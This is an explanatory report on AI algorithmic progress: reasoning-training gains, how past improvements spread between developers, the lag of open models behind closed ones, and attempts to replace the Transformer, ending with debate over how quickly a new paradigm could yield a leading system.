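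Part of the gain also requires more computation each time the model is used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on its "extended thinking" multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Comparing these models, Ho and Berg attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer thinking. If the two halves multiply to a tenfold gain, each is about threefold. They assumed that the newer Claude was essentially the older one with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

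The gain varied by task. About 10 percent of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement. Models hardly improved at guessing where a photograph was taken but improved a great deal at competition maths. Benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, so they probably overstate how much reasoning training helps with ordinary work.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Yue and colleagues argue that reasoning training mostly makes a model more reliable at things its base model could already do. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

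Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance per attempt of solving each of two problems, and training raises this to 60 percent on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. The average score on a single attempt rises from 2 to 30 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99 percent chance of solving each one, while the trained model can still solve only the first.

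The team found this pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, across maths, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better on one attempt, but base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and maths problems, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version within 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the working behind correct answers to 25 hard problems from a school-maths test and found that the base model had solved 24 of them at least once with valid reasoning.

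Distillation had a different effect. A small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This shows that a small model can acquire new abilities from a stronger one, but not whether DeepSeek-R1 got those abilities from its own base model or from reasoning training.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two replies from 2025 to the idea that the base model sets the limit. Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning training combined existing skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues found that it sometimes only strengthened existing behaviour and sometimes led the model to suddenly solve problems it had failed before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the idea.

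Shen and colleagues tested the question in chess, where they could check every move. They trained small Transformers on human games, then on examples of working through possible continuations, and finally by trial and error on puzzles. On easy puzzles, the last stage mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened wrong moves. This helps explain why their larger models improved when given one attempt at a puzzle but hardly improved when given 16 attempts.

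These results are compatible with much of what Yue and colleagues found, because a move that is rare in the base model is not strictly new. But the difference between drawing out an ability and adding one matters less in long tasks. If training raises the chance of getting each step right from 10 to 90 percent, the chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from one in ten billion to 35 percent. No realistic number of attempts would reveal the base model's ability to complete all ten. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether much more reasoning training would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

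### The need for a capable base model

Reasoning training has nothing to reinforce until the model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, a group of eight contains at least one success 57 percent of the time. If a weak base model's chance is one in a thousand, fewer than 1 percent of groups contain a success, and almost all the attempts are wasted.

In the chess experiments, a model's pretraining loss closely predicted its score after reasoning training, with a rank correlation of 0.93 after a little reasoning training and 0.99 after a lot. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster in the final stage. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for trial and error rose from 5 to 32 percent as total compute grew. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained mainly on maths, showed a similar link between pretraining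 and later gains.

The methods underlying reasoning training had existed for years before base models were good enough to benefit much from them, which is evidence that a large change becomes more useful as computing power grows. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably depends on scale in this way, but calls the evidence inconclusive. Nobody has measured its compute-equivalent gain across a wide range of scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. Such an experiment would be difficult because reasoning training comes after many other choices about data and pretraining.

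### Returns to more reasoning training

Once the method works, its gains seem to grow smoothly with compute. A formula that Khatri and colleagues proposed in 2025 gives performance R after reasoning training with compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting performance, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply performance rises. Most research runs stop well below the ceiling. In that range, Shen and colleagues use a simpler rule in which every tenfold increase in compute raises performance by the same amount.

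*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both formulas fitted existing results closely. In maths, they also gave reliable predictions for up to twice the compute used in the fit, but predictions for programming and planning were less accurate. Doubling the compute is a very small increase compared with the many orders of magnitude over which pretraining loss follows a power law, so the smooth fits are weak evidence about what much larger runs will do.

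Developers could scale up reasoning training unusually fast at first because it used little compute. If it starts at 1 percent of the compute used for pretraining, increasing it a hundredfold only about doubles the total. After that, scaling it further is as expensive as any other increase in training compute. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, predicts on these grounds that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Scores on the index don't yet show whether this is happening. In the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, the best score was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 reached in June, while the trend for reasoning models predicted about 165. That shortfall is just within the trend's 90 percent range, and the score of 167 on Epoch AI's separate page for GPT-6 Astra is back above the trend.

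## How past software improvements have spread

OpenAI kept the details of o1's training secret, yet DeepSeek released a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, about four months after o1-preview. If rivals can always copy a better learning algorithm that quickly, its inventor gets only a short lead. But some earlier improvements took years to spread, even when their inventors had published everything.

### Ideas, code, weights and outputs

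Ideas are the easiest thing to copy. A company can learn from a paper or a new employee that a method works, but it must still write the software and find suitable settings. Published code saves much of that work. Published *weights* (the values of a trained model's parameters) let anyone with enough hardware run the model the same day or train it further, although they don't reveal the training data. Even if a company publishes nothing, its customers can save its model's answers and train another model on them. This passes on some of the model's abilities but not the learning algorithm that produced them.

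Free software can still take a long time to have an effect. FlashAttention, released in 2022, speeds up attention by calculating it in small blocks that fit in a chip's fastest memory. Its results match those of the older code apart from rounding, so developers can use it with an existing model and get the extra speed at once. Multi-query attention saves memory by making a layer's attention heads share some of their calculations. This changes the network, so an existing model needs more training before it can use the method. According to Josephson, the method also started slowly because researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew.

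Developers usually have to train a model from scratch to use a new architecture. A new optimizer can't improve a finished model, so they can use it only in their next training run. Reasoning training is quicker to adopt because developers can apply it to a base model they already have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats three months as a plausible length for a new training run. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would therefore still be months behind if the method required a new model.

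### The Transformer, from 2017

Google researchers published the Transformer, along with code, in June 2017. ELMo, one of the leading language models of early 2018, still used the older LSTM. OpenAI's first GPT followed in June 2018 and Google's BERT in October, both built on the Transformer. Google released BERT's code and weights, so other groups could adapt it to their own tasks without repeating the original training. Within about two years of the first paper, the Transformer had become the usual choice for new language models.

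The transformer took longer to reach image recognition. In October 2020 Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them like words. It did worse than comparable networks of the older kind when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on hundreds of millions, which few other groups had.

In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which relies heavily on attention, won a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind had described only the outline of its design, but a small academic team used that outline to build a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team published it about seven months later, on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full paper. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the training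 compute.

### Mixture-of-experts layers, from 2017

Google researchers added mixture-of-experts layers to LSTMs in another 2017 paper. Most developers of open models took more than six years to follow. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, and *Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 among later models with these layers. Meta still chose a dense Transformer for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, to keep training stable. Developers of closed models may have switched earlier, but most no longer publish their architectures.

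The delay occurred even though the method was public from the start, because the layers were hard to train. A small component called a router selects which experts handle each token, and it can end up sending nearly all tokens to a few of them. The other experts then learn little, and the chips that hold the busy experts slow down the rest. Developers usually discouraged this with an extra penalty in the training objective, but *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that too large a penalty makes the model worse.

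DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bonus affects which experts the router chooses but not how much weight their outputs get. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

Experts are also on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them. This matters mainly in large training runs, which are also where the method saves the most money. A company that read the paper in 2017 might have had no good reason to solve these problems until its models were much bigger.

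### Muon, from 2024

The optimizer AdamW was the default for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It sets the size of each update separately for every parameter. Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators released in 2024, treats a layer's parameters as a whole matrix and reshapes each update so that no single direction dominates. It was first tested at small scale, and it improved the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35, according to its PyPI page.

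Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, adapted Muon for larger runs by adding weight decay and rescaling the updates to match the typical size of AdamW's. Moonshot first used Muon to train a 16-billion-parameter model, then used it for Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 also uses Muon. Muon therefore went from a public speed contest to the main models of two major developers in under two years.

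Open code helped Muon spread. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (May 2025) adapted an experimental version from Google DeepMind's Optax library. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, now includes Muon with an option that lets developers keep the learning rate and weight decay they had chosen for AdamW. This removes much of the tuning a new optimizer usually requires.

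Doubts about scale and an engineering problem held back the Muon optimizer. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that an optimizer's advantage in small models may not survive in models with billions of parameters. In theory, Muon should add only 0.5 percent to the computation of a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but *Dion* (2025) found that the existing software repeated the same work on many chips, so the actual increase would be larger.

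It is also unclear how large the benefit is. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer reaches a given loss with about half of AdamW's compute. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares the two on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. It finds only that Muon matches or beats AdamW at the usual batch size (the amount of text processed before each update), with a larger advantage at larger batch sizes. Those runs used around 5 × 10²² operations, about a sixtieth of the compute for Kimi K2. Kimi K2 shows that Muon works at the larger scale, but a single run can't show how AdamW would have done.

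### Reasoning training, from September 2024

When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it did not publish how it had trained the model and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but rivals already had clues. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, mentions an earlier OpenAI paper on rewarding steps of reasoning and the hiring of Noam Brown, known for his work on game-playing AI. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on having models do more computation before answering.

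DeepSeek had the method working by December 2024, since it trained DeepSeek-V3 partly on the outputs of an early model in the R1 series. It released R1 in January 2025, with weights and a paper. The essay *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but says it didn't fully catch up. Cloutier and colleagues found that no open model matched o1-preview until DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out. The improved R1 scores 142.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to the 142.7 of the full o1 from December 2024.

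Closed companies were also quick. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Epoch AI reports an unconfirmed rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement, but even if it had, a working experiment is far from a finished product.

R1's release then made copying easier for everyone else. DeepSeek used about 800,000 of R1's outputs, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models that Alibaba had published. One with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 71.5 percent, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8 percent. Willison (2025) quoted Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who follows open models, as saying that some Chinese companies with leading scores began working on general-purpose models only after DeepSeek's success. Lambert said many had needed only about six months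 to get close to the best open models.

Reasoning training spread much faster than mixture-of-experts layers, even though its inventors kept it secret and the layers were published openly. It spread quickly because several companies were already working on the problem and had suitable base models, and o1's scores showed that the effort would be worthwhile.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost to train

DeepSeek-V3 was the base model for R1, and DeepSeek published its efficiency measures in detail:

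| Measure | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters |
| Latent attention | The model stores a compressed record of earlier text, which saves memory during use |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Chips handle shorter numbers faster and need less memory for them |
| Overlapping work | Chips exchange data while they calculate, so they spend less time waiting |
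| Multi-token prediction | The model learns to predict more than the next token, which improved its benchmark scores |

The full training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for sale in China, with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, or just under two months on 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the training cost $5.576 million. Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.84 million H100 hours, according to Josephson, or 11 times as many.

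DeepSeek-V3 took fewer chip-hours to train than Llama 3.1 405B mostly because it used fewer parameters on each token, which meant less arithmetic. Llama 3.1 405B used all of its 405 billion parameters on each of 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters on each of 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, fewer by a factor of 11.5. Both runs performed about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour. DeepSeek's engineering let it match Meta's rate on weaker chips.

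The $5.576 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It presumably also leaves out the cost of the R1-series model whose outputs DeepSeek-V3 learned from. A newcomer couldn't have invented and trained DeepSeek-V3 for that sum, but a company that read the report could avoid some of the research. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used a very similar architecture about six months after DeepSeek-V3 came out.

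### How far open models trail closed ones

The time open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match closed ones is a rough measure of how long a lead lasts. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is clearly better. If the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher, the recent lag is six months.

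Other estimates cover particular models and skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability and found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten in its tests of models from 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026). In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) estimated the lag using the Artificial Analysis index, while Cloutier and colleagues used tasks that require long stretches of independent work. The newest figures, from September and October 2026, are on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

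| Test | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Long independent tasks | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| Long independent tasks | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| Hacking index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | best open models | about 7 |

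Cloutier and colleagues think open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI, but they base this on three eras they defined themselves. The rest of the evidence shows no clear trend, since AISI's estimate of the lag shrank while Epoch AI's general estimate grew slightly.

The true gap between open and closed models is probably larger than the general indexes show. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best systems. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found in August 2026 that Kimi K3 set a record for open models on hacking tasks but was far behind the leading American models.

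### How long one developer could keep a lead

Around the time of GPT-4 Turbo's release in late 2023, a guest on the newsletter ChinaTalk said that the leading companies now kept their research private. The guest said no open model was close to GPT-4 and thought the gap was widening. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, caught up in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. Measuring from the release date understates OpenAI's lead, because it had finished training GPT-4 about seven months earlier. Its full lead over open developers was nearly two years.

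A company can't easily keep an advance secret while selling a product that uses it, because the release proves that the result is possible and customers can record the outputs. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1's outputs. It thinks distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, though the developer still needs its own reinforcement learning to build broad reasoning skills.

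Researchers carry ideas between large and small companies when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but the largest companies can afford to hire people back. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

Unequal compute gives the leaders a more lasting advantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the developer of the GLM models) combined. That gap stays the same if everyone adopts an improvement that helps everyone equally. Some improvements help the largest developers more. MiniMax and Zhipu still use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that copying has not replaced their own research.

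At the frontier's recent pace of about fifteenfold a year, a developer with equally good software and a tenth of the compute should be about ten months behind. The measured lags are shorter, probably because distillation and careful engineering make up for some of the missing compute, though benchmarks that overstate the trailing models' abilities may also be part of the reason. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, scored within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index less than six months later, using about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute.

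A company that released a system built on a better algorithm could therefore expect rivals to produce a rough copy within about four to nine months, if they had enough compute and a suitable starting point. Its total lead could approach two years if it worked in private first or if the method needed very large training runs. Even two years may be too low an estimate for a well-kept secret, because the known cases are all improvements that somebody eventually published or sold. A company could also use its best system only for its own research, which would give rivals no outputs to learn from.

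### If the new algorithm were unusually cheap

Large training runs and the engineering they require have caused many of these delays. An algorithm like the one Byrnes expects would avoid most of those delays. He imagines a training run of about 2 × 10²² operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could finish it in about eight hours if the algorithm used them as efficiently as DeepSeek did in 2024. A company with that many chips could test dozens of versions of a rival's method in a month, and small groups could do the same more slowly.

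Other developers would also be quicker to recognise the value of a learning algorithm that needed little compute. Multi-query attention looked unimportant in small models, while Muon drew attention through experiments that cost a few hundred dollars or less. If such an algorithm clearly beat language models in a test costing that little, its published code might spread within weeks.

Before publication, however, an algorithm that needs little compute could be easier to hide than reasoning training was. A few people could develop it without a large cluster, outside investors or paying customers, so rivals would have fewer employees to hire away and no public outputs to copy. Distillation would also be less useful. A language model trained on the new system's answers might learn many of its results, but if Byrnes is right about the limits of language models, it would not learn to find new results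 in the same way.

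## Attempts to replace the Transformer

Byrnes's brain-like algorithm is hypothetical, but researchers have built many alternatives to the Transformer. Most address one of two weaknesses: attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, and a model stops learning once its developers release it.

Attention lets each token draw on all the earlier ones. A text of n tokens contains about n²/2 pairs of tokens, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the work of attention. The usual estimate of training computation, six operations per parameter per token, leaves out this work, but the omission matters little for short texts. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations to process one token, not counting attention to earlier tokens. If the model has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers, attending to 27,000 earlier tokens takes another 14 billion operations,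 and attending to a million takes over 500 billion.

The model also has to store information about every token it has read. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that after 32,000 tokens, this information takes up 512 megabytes for each full-attention layer in a model of this size, or 128 megabytes with a common space-saving design.

Models do not learn after release because developers freeze the parameters once training ends, so anything new in the context window is gone by the next conversation. Simply continuing to train a network on each new experience can make it lose older skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

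### A memory of fixed size

*Linear attention* replaces the growing record of past tokens with a grid of numbers, S, whose size never changes. Each token supplies a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, which is the information to store. In the DeltaNet family of designs, the layer looks up what S already holds under k, compares it with v and writes in the difference:

S_new = S + b(v − Sk)kᵀ

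The number b sets the strength of the correction. If b is 1 and k has length 1, looking up k afterwards returns exactly v. A later version, Gated DeltaNet, also lets old contents fade. The work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, and a Gated DeltaNet layer in Merrill and colleagues' model needs only about one megabyte.

The disadvantage is unreliable recall. Keys in that model have 96 numbers, so each grid can hold at most 96 values without interference between them, whereas full attention can access any earlier token.

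Mamba, published in 2023, belongs to a related family called *state-space models*, which also carry a fixed-size memory through the text. Its inventors tested it with up to 2.8 billion parameters and reported that it matched Transformers twice its size.

xLSTM, a modernised LSTM that can process a text in parallel during training, has had a more thorough test. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 292 Transformers and 380 xLSTMs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute at every scale they tried, up to 8.5 × 10²² operations. Its layers spend less on relating tokens to one another, so the same budget pays for a larger network.

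The result is impressive for a design without full attention, but the Transformers in the comparison were dense models in the style of Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Several of the researchers also work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM. The largest run used less than 0.5% of GPT-4's training compute, and no leading language model is known to use xLSTM.

### Hybrids reach the frontier

Developers of larger models have mostly mixed the two kinds of layer. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear among the models that adopted linear attention. Many of these hybrids keep full attention in about a quarter of their layers:

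| Model | Total parameters | Layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion | 1 in 4 |
| Kimi Linear | 48 billion | 7 of 27 |
| Qwen3-Next | 80 billion | 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.5 | up to 397 billion | 1 in 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 24 of 93 |

Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, ran the cleanest comparison. In their earlier Transformer, Olmo 3, three-quarters of the layers could attend only to recent tokens. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, kept the full-attention layers and trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49 percent fewer. These gains, about 1.5-fold and twofold, equal five to seven months of progress if efficiency triples each year.

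The hybrid was also better than Olmo 3 at finding information in texts of 64,000 tokens, scoring 85 percent against 71, though part of that gain came from a different way of extending the context. At 4,000 tokens it did slightly worse.

The hybrid's gain over the Transformer may not grow with scale, unlike the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. In models with up to about a billion parameters, Merrill and colleagues couldn't distinguish the hybrid's exponents from the Transformer's. When they fixed both exponents at 0.22, the constant in the data term of the scaling law was 94.9 for the Transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. This implies that the Transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as much training text as the hybrid at any scale.

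In their more flexible fit, the saving grows from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion, but this fit is much less certain. At 10²² operations, the range for the difference in loss includes zero. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) found the opposite trend in much smaller networks, where DeltaNet's advantage over full attention shrank and then disappeared as the layers got wider. So far there is little sign of another improvement that becomes enormous with scale.

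Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, showed that the approach works in a leading model. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. Its 69 linear layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes that Moonshot made the model 58 times larger while keeping almost exactly the same share of full attention. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, K3 came second to Claude Fable 5, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

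Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. That figure includes the effects of the new attention, sparser experts, better data and other changes. It is still slightly below the usual threefold yearly gain, so the largest known change to a leading model's attention layers produced no visible jump in efficiency.

Later changes have been small. K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, keeps the 69 linear layers but limits each of the other 24 to at most 2,048 selected earlier tokens at a time. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi's version lowered the loss by about 0.02. A Russian news report, *ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей* (2026), describes an AI system that searched for better designs by running 1,773 experiments on linear attention. The best design's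 average test score was 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet's, while Mamba-2's was 0.34 points higher.

Some of the move to linear attention has been reversed. MiniMax used it in MiniMax-01 in January 2025 but returned to full attention with MiniMax-M2 that October, after finding that its hybrids of linear and full attention were weaker at multi-step reasoning.

### Learning after release

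Linear attention already learns from the text it processes, in a limited sense. DeltaNet updates its grid with one step of gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, on the squared difference between v and the value stored under k. But the grid holds little information, and it normally starts empty for each new text.

Google researchers extended this idea in 2025 with *nested learning*, which treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In an ordinary Transformer, the context changes with every token, while the parameters never change after training. Their design, Hope, adds parts that update at intermediate rates, so that the model can keep some of what it reads for longer without overwriting everything else. In tests with up to 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Hope predicted text better than a Transformer of the same size.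 The largest run took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, a 25,000th of GPT-4's training compute, and was far too short to show whether a model could build up expertise over months of work.

Companies are also trying to replace the Transformer. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviews the chief executive of Pathway, which wants to build models that learn from experience. This aim is not yet evidence of a working replacement.

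Commercial reasons may explain part of the delay. One reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that developers replace their models every few months, so if each customer's copy learned separately, the customer would have to start again with every upgrade. Another reader argued that a model that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would be useless at work, because someone would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times. If that is right, years of steady improvement could have little practical effect until a model learned nearly as fast as a person, and the effect could then be sudden. Developers could still measure the improvement in the meantime.

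### Puzzle solvers and world models

The Tiny Recursive Model, which a researcher at Samsung published in October 2025, has only 7 million parameters. It makes up for its size by running the same two layers repeatedly. The model keeps a draft answer and working notes, revises the notes several times, uses them to improve the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. It scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, and 8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Several language models thousands of times larger scored lower at the time, though others have since scored much higher.

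This is an example of a small network beating large ones with a different method. But the model can't read or write text, and its developer trained separate versions for ARC-AGI, Sudoku and mazes. The ARC-AGI version uses attention, so it is more a new way of training and running Transformer-like layers than a replacement for them.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, wants to replace the training objective. He thinks AI should learn a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. Meta's V-JEPA 2, built on his ideas, was trained on more than a million hours of video to predict hidden parts of it. It predicts a summary of the hidden parts instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should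 pick up and move objects in a laboratory that wasn't in its training data. The model has about 1.2 billion parameters and is itself a Transformer. Nobody has shown that this approach can match language models at programming or mathematics.

### What absorption means for an abrupt replacement

Linear attention has become a component of models that are otherwise much like their predecessors. Adopting an idea this way makes a jump less likely. A developer can change one type of layer, keep the same data, optimizer and expert layers, and compare the new model with the old one at several sizes. Rivals can also copy the component without rebuilding the rest of their models.

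However, only ideas that fit into a Transformer can spread like this. An algorithm that needed a different objective, different hardware and constant learning might not work as a single layer in a language model, so the success of hybrids is little evidence of how such an algorithm would arrive.

The Transformer's survival since 2017 is only weak evidence that it will last. If the chance of a full replacement were 10 percent every year, there would still be a 39 percent chance of nine years passing without one, and a 65 percent chance of a replacement in the following ten years. Most rivals have also been trained with far less compute than the leading Transformers, so their tests would miss a method that works well only at large scale.

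In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues separate *evolutions* of current methods from *paradigm shifts*. They count longer memory, continual learning and better decision-making by AI agents as evolutions, and expect human-level AI to need some of them. A paradigm shift would be a more dramatic change, such as a completely new architecture or hardware that works more like neurons. They think developers will probably turn to paradigm shifts when current methods stop improving, but consider it nearly impossible to predict what those shifts will be or do.

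That conclusion follows partly from their definitions. If an approach counts as an evolution once many researchers are working on it with leading models, the remaining approaches will be obscure. Genewein and colleagues do not dismiss paradigm shifts for being unpredictable, and they leave open whether current methods have a fundamental limit.

### Forecasting the next paradigm

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also from 2026, attempts a forecast anyway. It is aimed at people who think language models can never reach human-level AI and conclude that the danger must be distant. The essay relies on *Lindy's Law*, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a paradigm has lasted T years, the rule gives this chance that it will last at least t more:

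T/(T + t)

The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives it an even chance of lasting another nine years, a 25 percent chance of being overtaken within three, and a 25 percent chance of lasting at least 27 more. Deep learning as a whole, which the essay dates to 2010, has a 25 percent chance of being overtaken within about five years. By these estimates, an early replacement of the Transformer is plausible enough to be a concern, but not likely.

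Readers objected that a single case is hardly a basis for statistics. A companion essay, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, recommends the rule for "conditions of true ignorance". One reader argued that AI doesn't meet that condition because people know the dates of earlier advances, and thought the intervals between them were regular or even shrinking. But the intervals depend on which advances are counted. Including chatbots in 2022 and reasoning training in 2024 makes them look short, though neither advance replaced the Transformer.

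The essay also predicts that a new paradigm would not disrupt the trend. Companies have no reason to risk one while larger language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, they would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, and progress would resume from the same point at about the same rate.

This is plausible for a component like linear attention, but doubtful for a complete replacement, given another of the essay's arguments. The Transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, and the essay attributes most of that time to scaling up. It argues that because the data centres now exist, a company will be able to give the next paradigm enormous compute very quickly. An algorithm that skipped those years of gradual scaling could produce a jump instead of continuing the old trend.

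## How much work separates a first result from a leading system

Existing data centres would let a company scale up a new learning algorithm quickly, but someone would still have to turn the first working version into a good one. If a small team could do that in a few months, the public might see almost nothing before a very capable system appeared. If it took thousands of people several years, rivals, customers and governments would see many versions along the way.

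Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is low enough that, even at its upper end, ten people could do the work in three years. In *Foom & Doom 1* he contrasts this with *AI 2027*, which by his reading requires millions of person-years for the same progress. Ten thousand researchers would need a century to do even one million person-years of work, so that scenario depends on AI systems doing most of the research.

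### Where the count begins

Byrnes starts counting the work needed only once a system can do impressive intellectual tasks that language models can't, and many people therefore expect it to lead to human-level AI soon. He accepts that reaching that point will take a lot of work. Until then, he expects the method to resemble probabilistic programming today, which has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but attracts little general interest.

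He thinks most of the difficulty comes before this point because the system would not copy human text. It would have to reach ordinary understanding on its own, and any flaw that could keep it from superintelligence would probably have stopped it earlier. He says AlphaZero took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled player and very little more to take far beyond any human. If developers got stuck, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the brain's remaining tricks. He thinks a single training run might complete the step within a week.

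Greenblatt's main reply is that an algorithm with a simple core can still take many years to develop, as language models did. He adds that chess and Go programs took years to go from the level of ordinary players to that of champions. He estimates from AlphaZero's results that going from a skilled player to far above the best human, a climb of 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, takes 30 to 300 times more compute. He expects slower gains for AI in general around the level of top humans, at about 1.2 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same climb would take about 38,000 times more compute.

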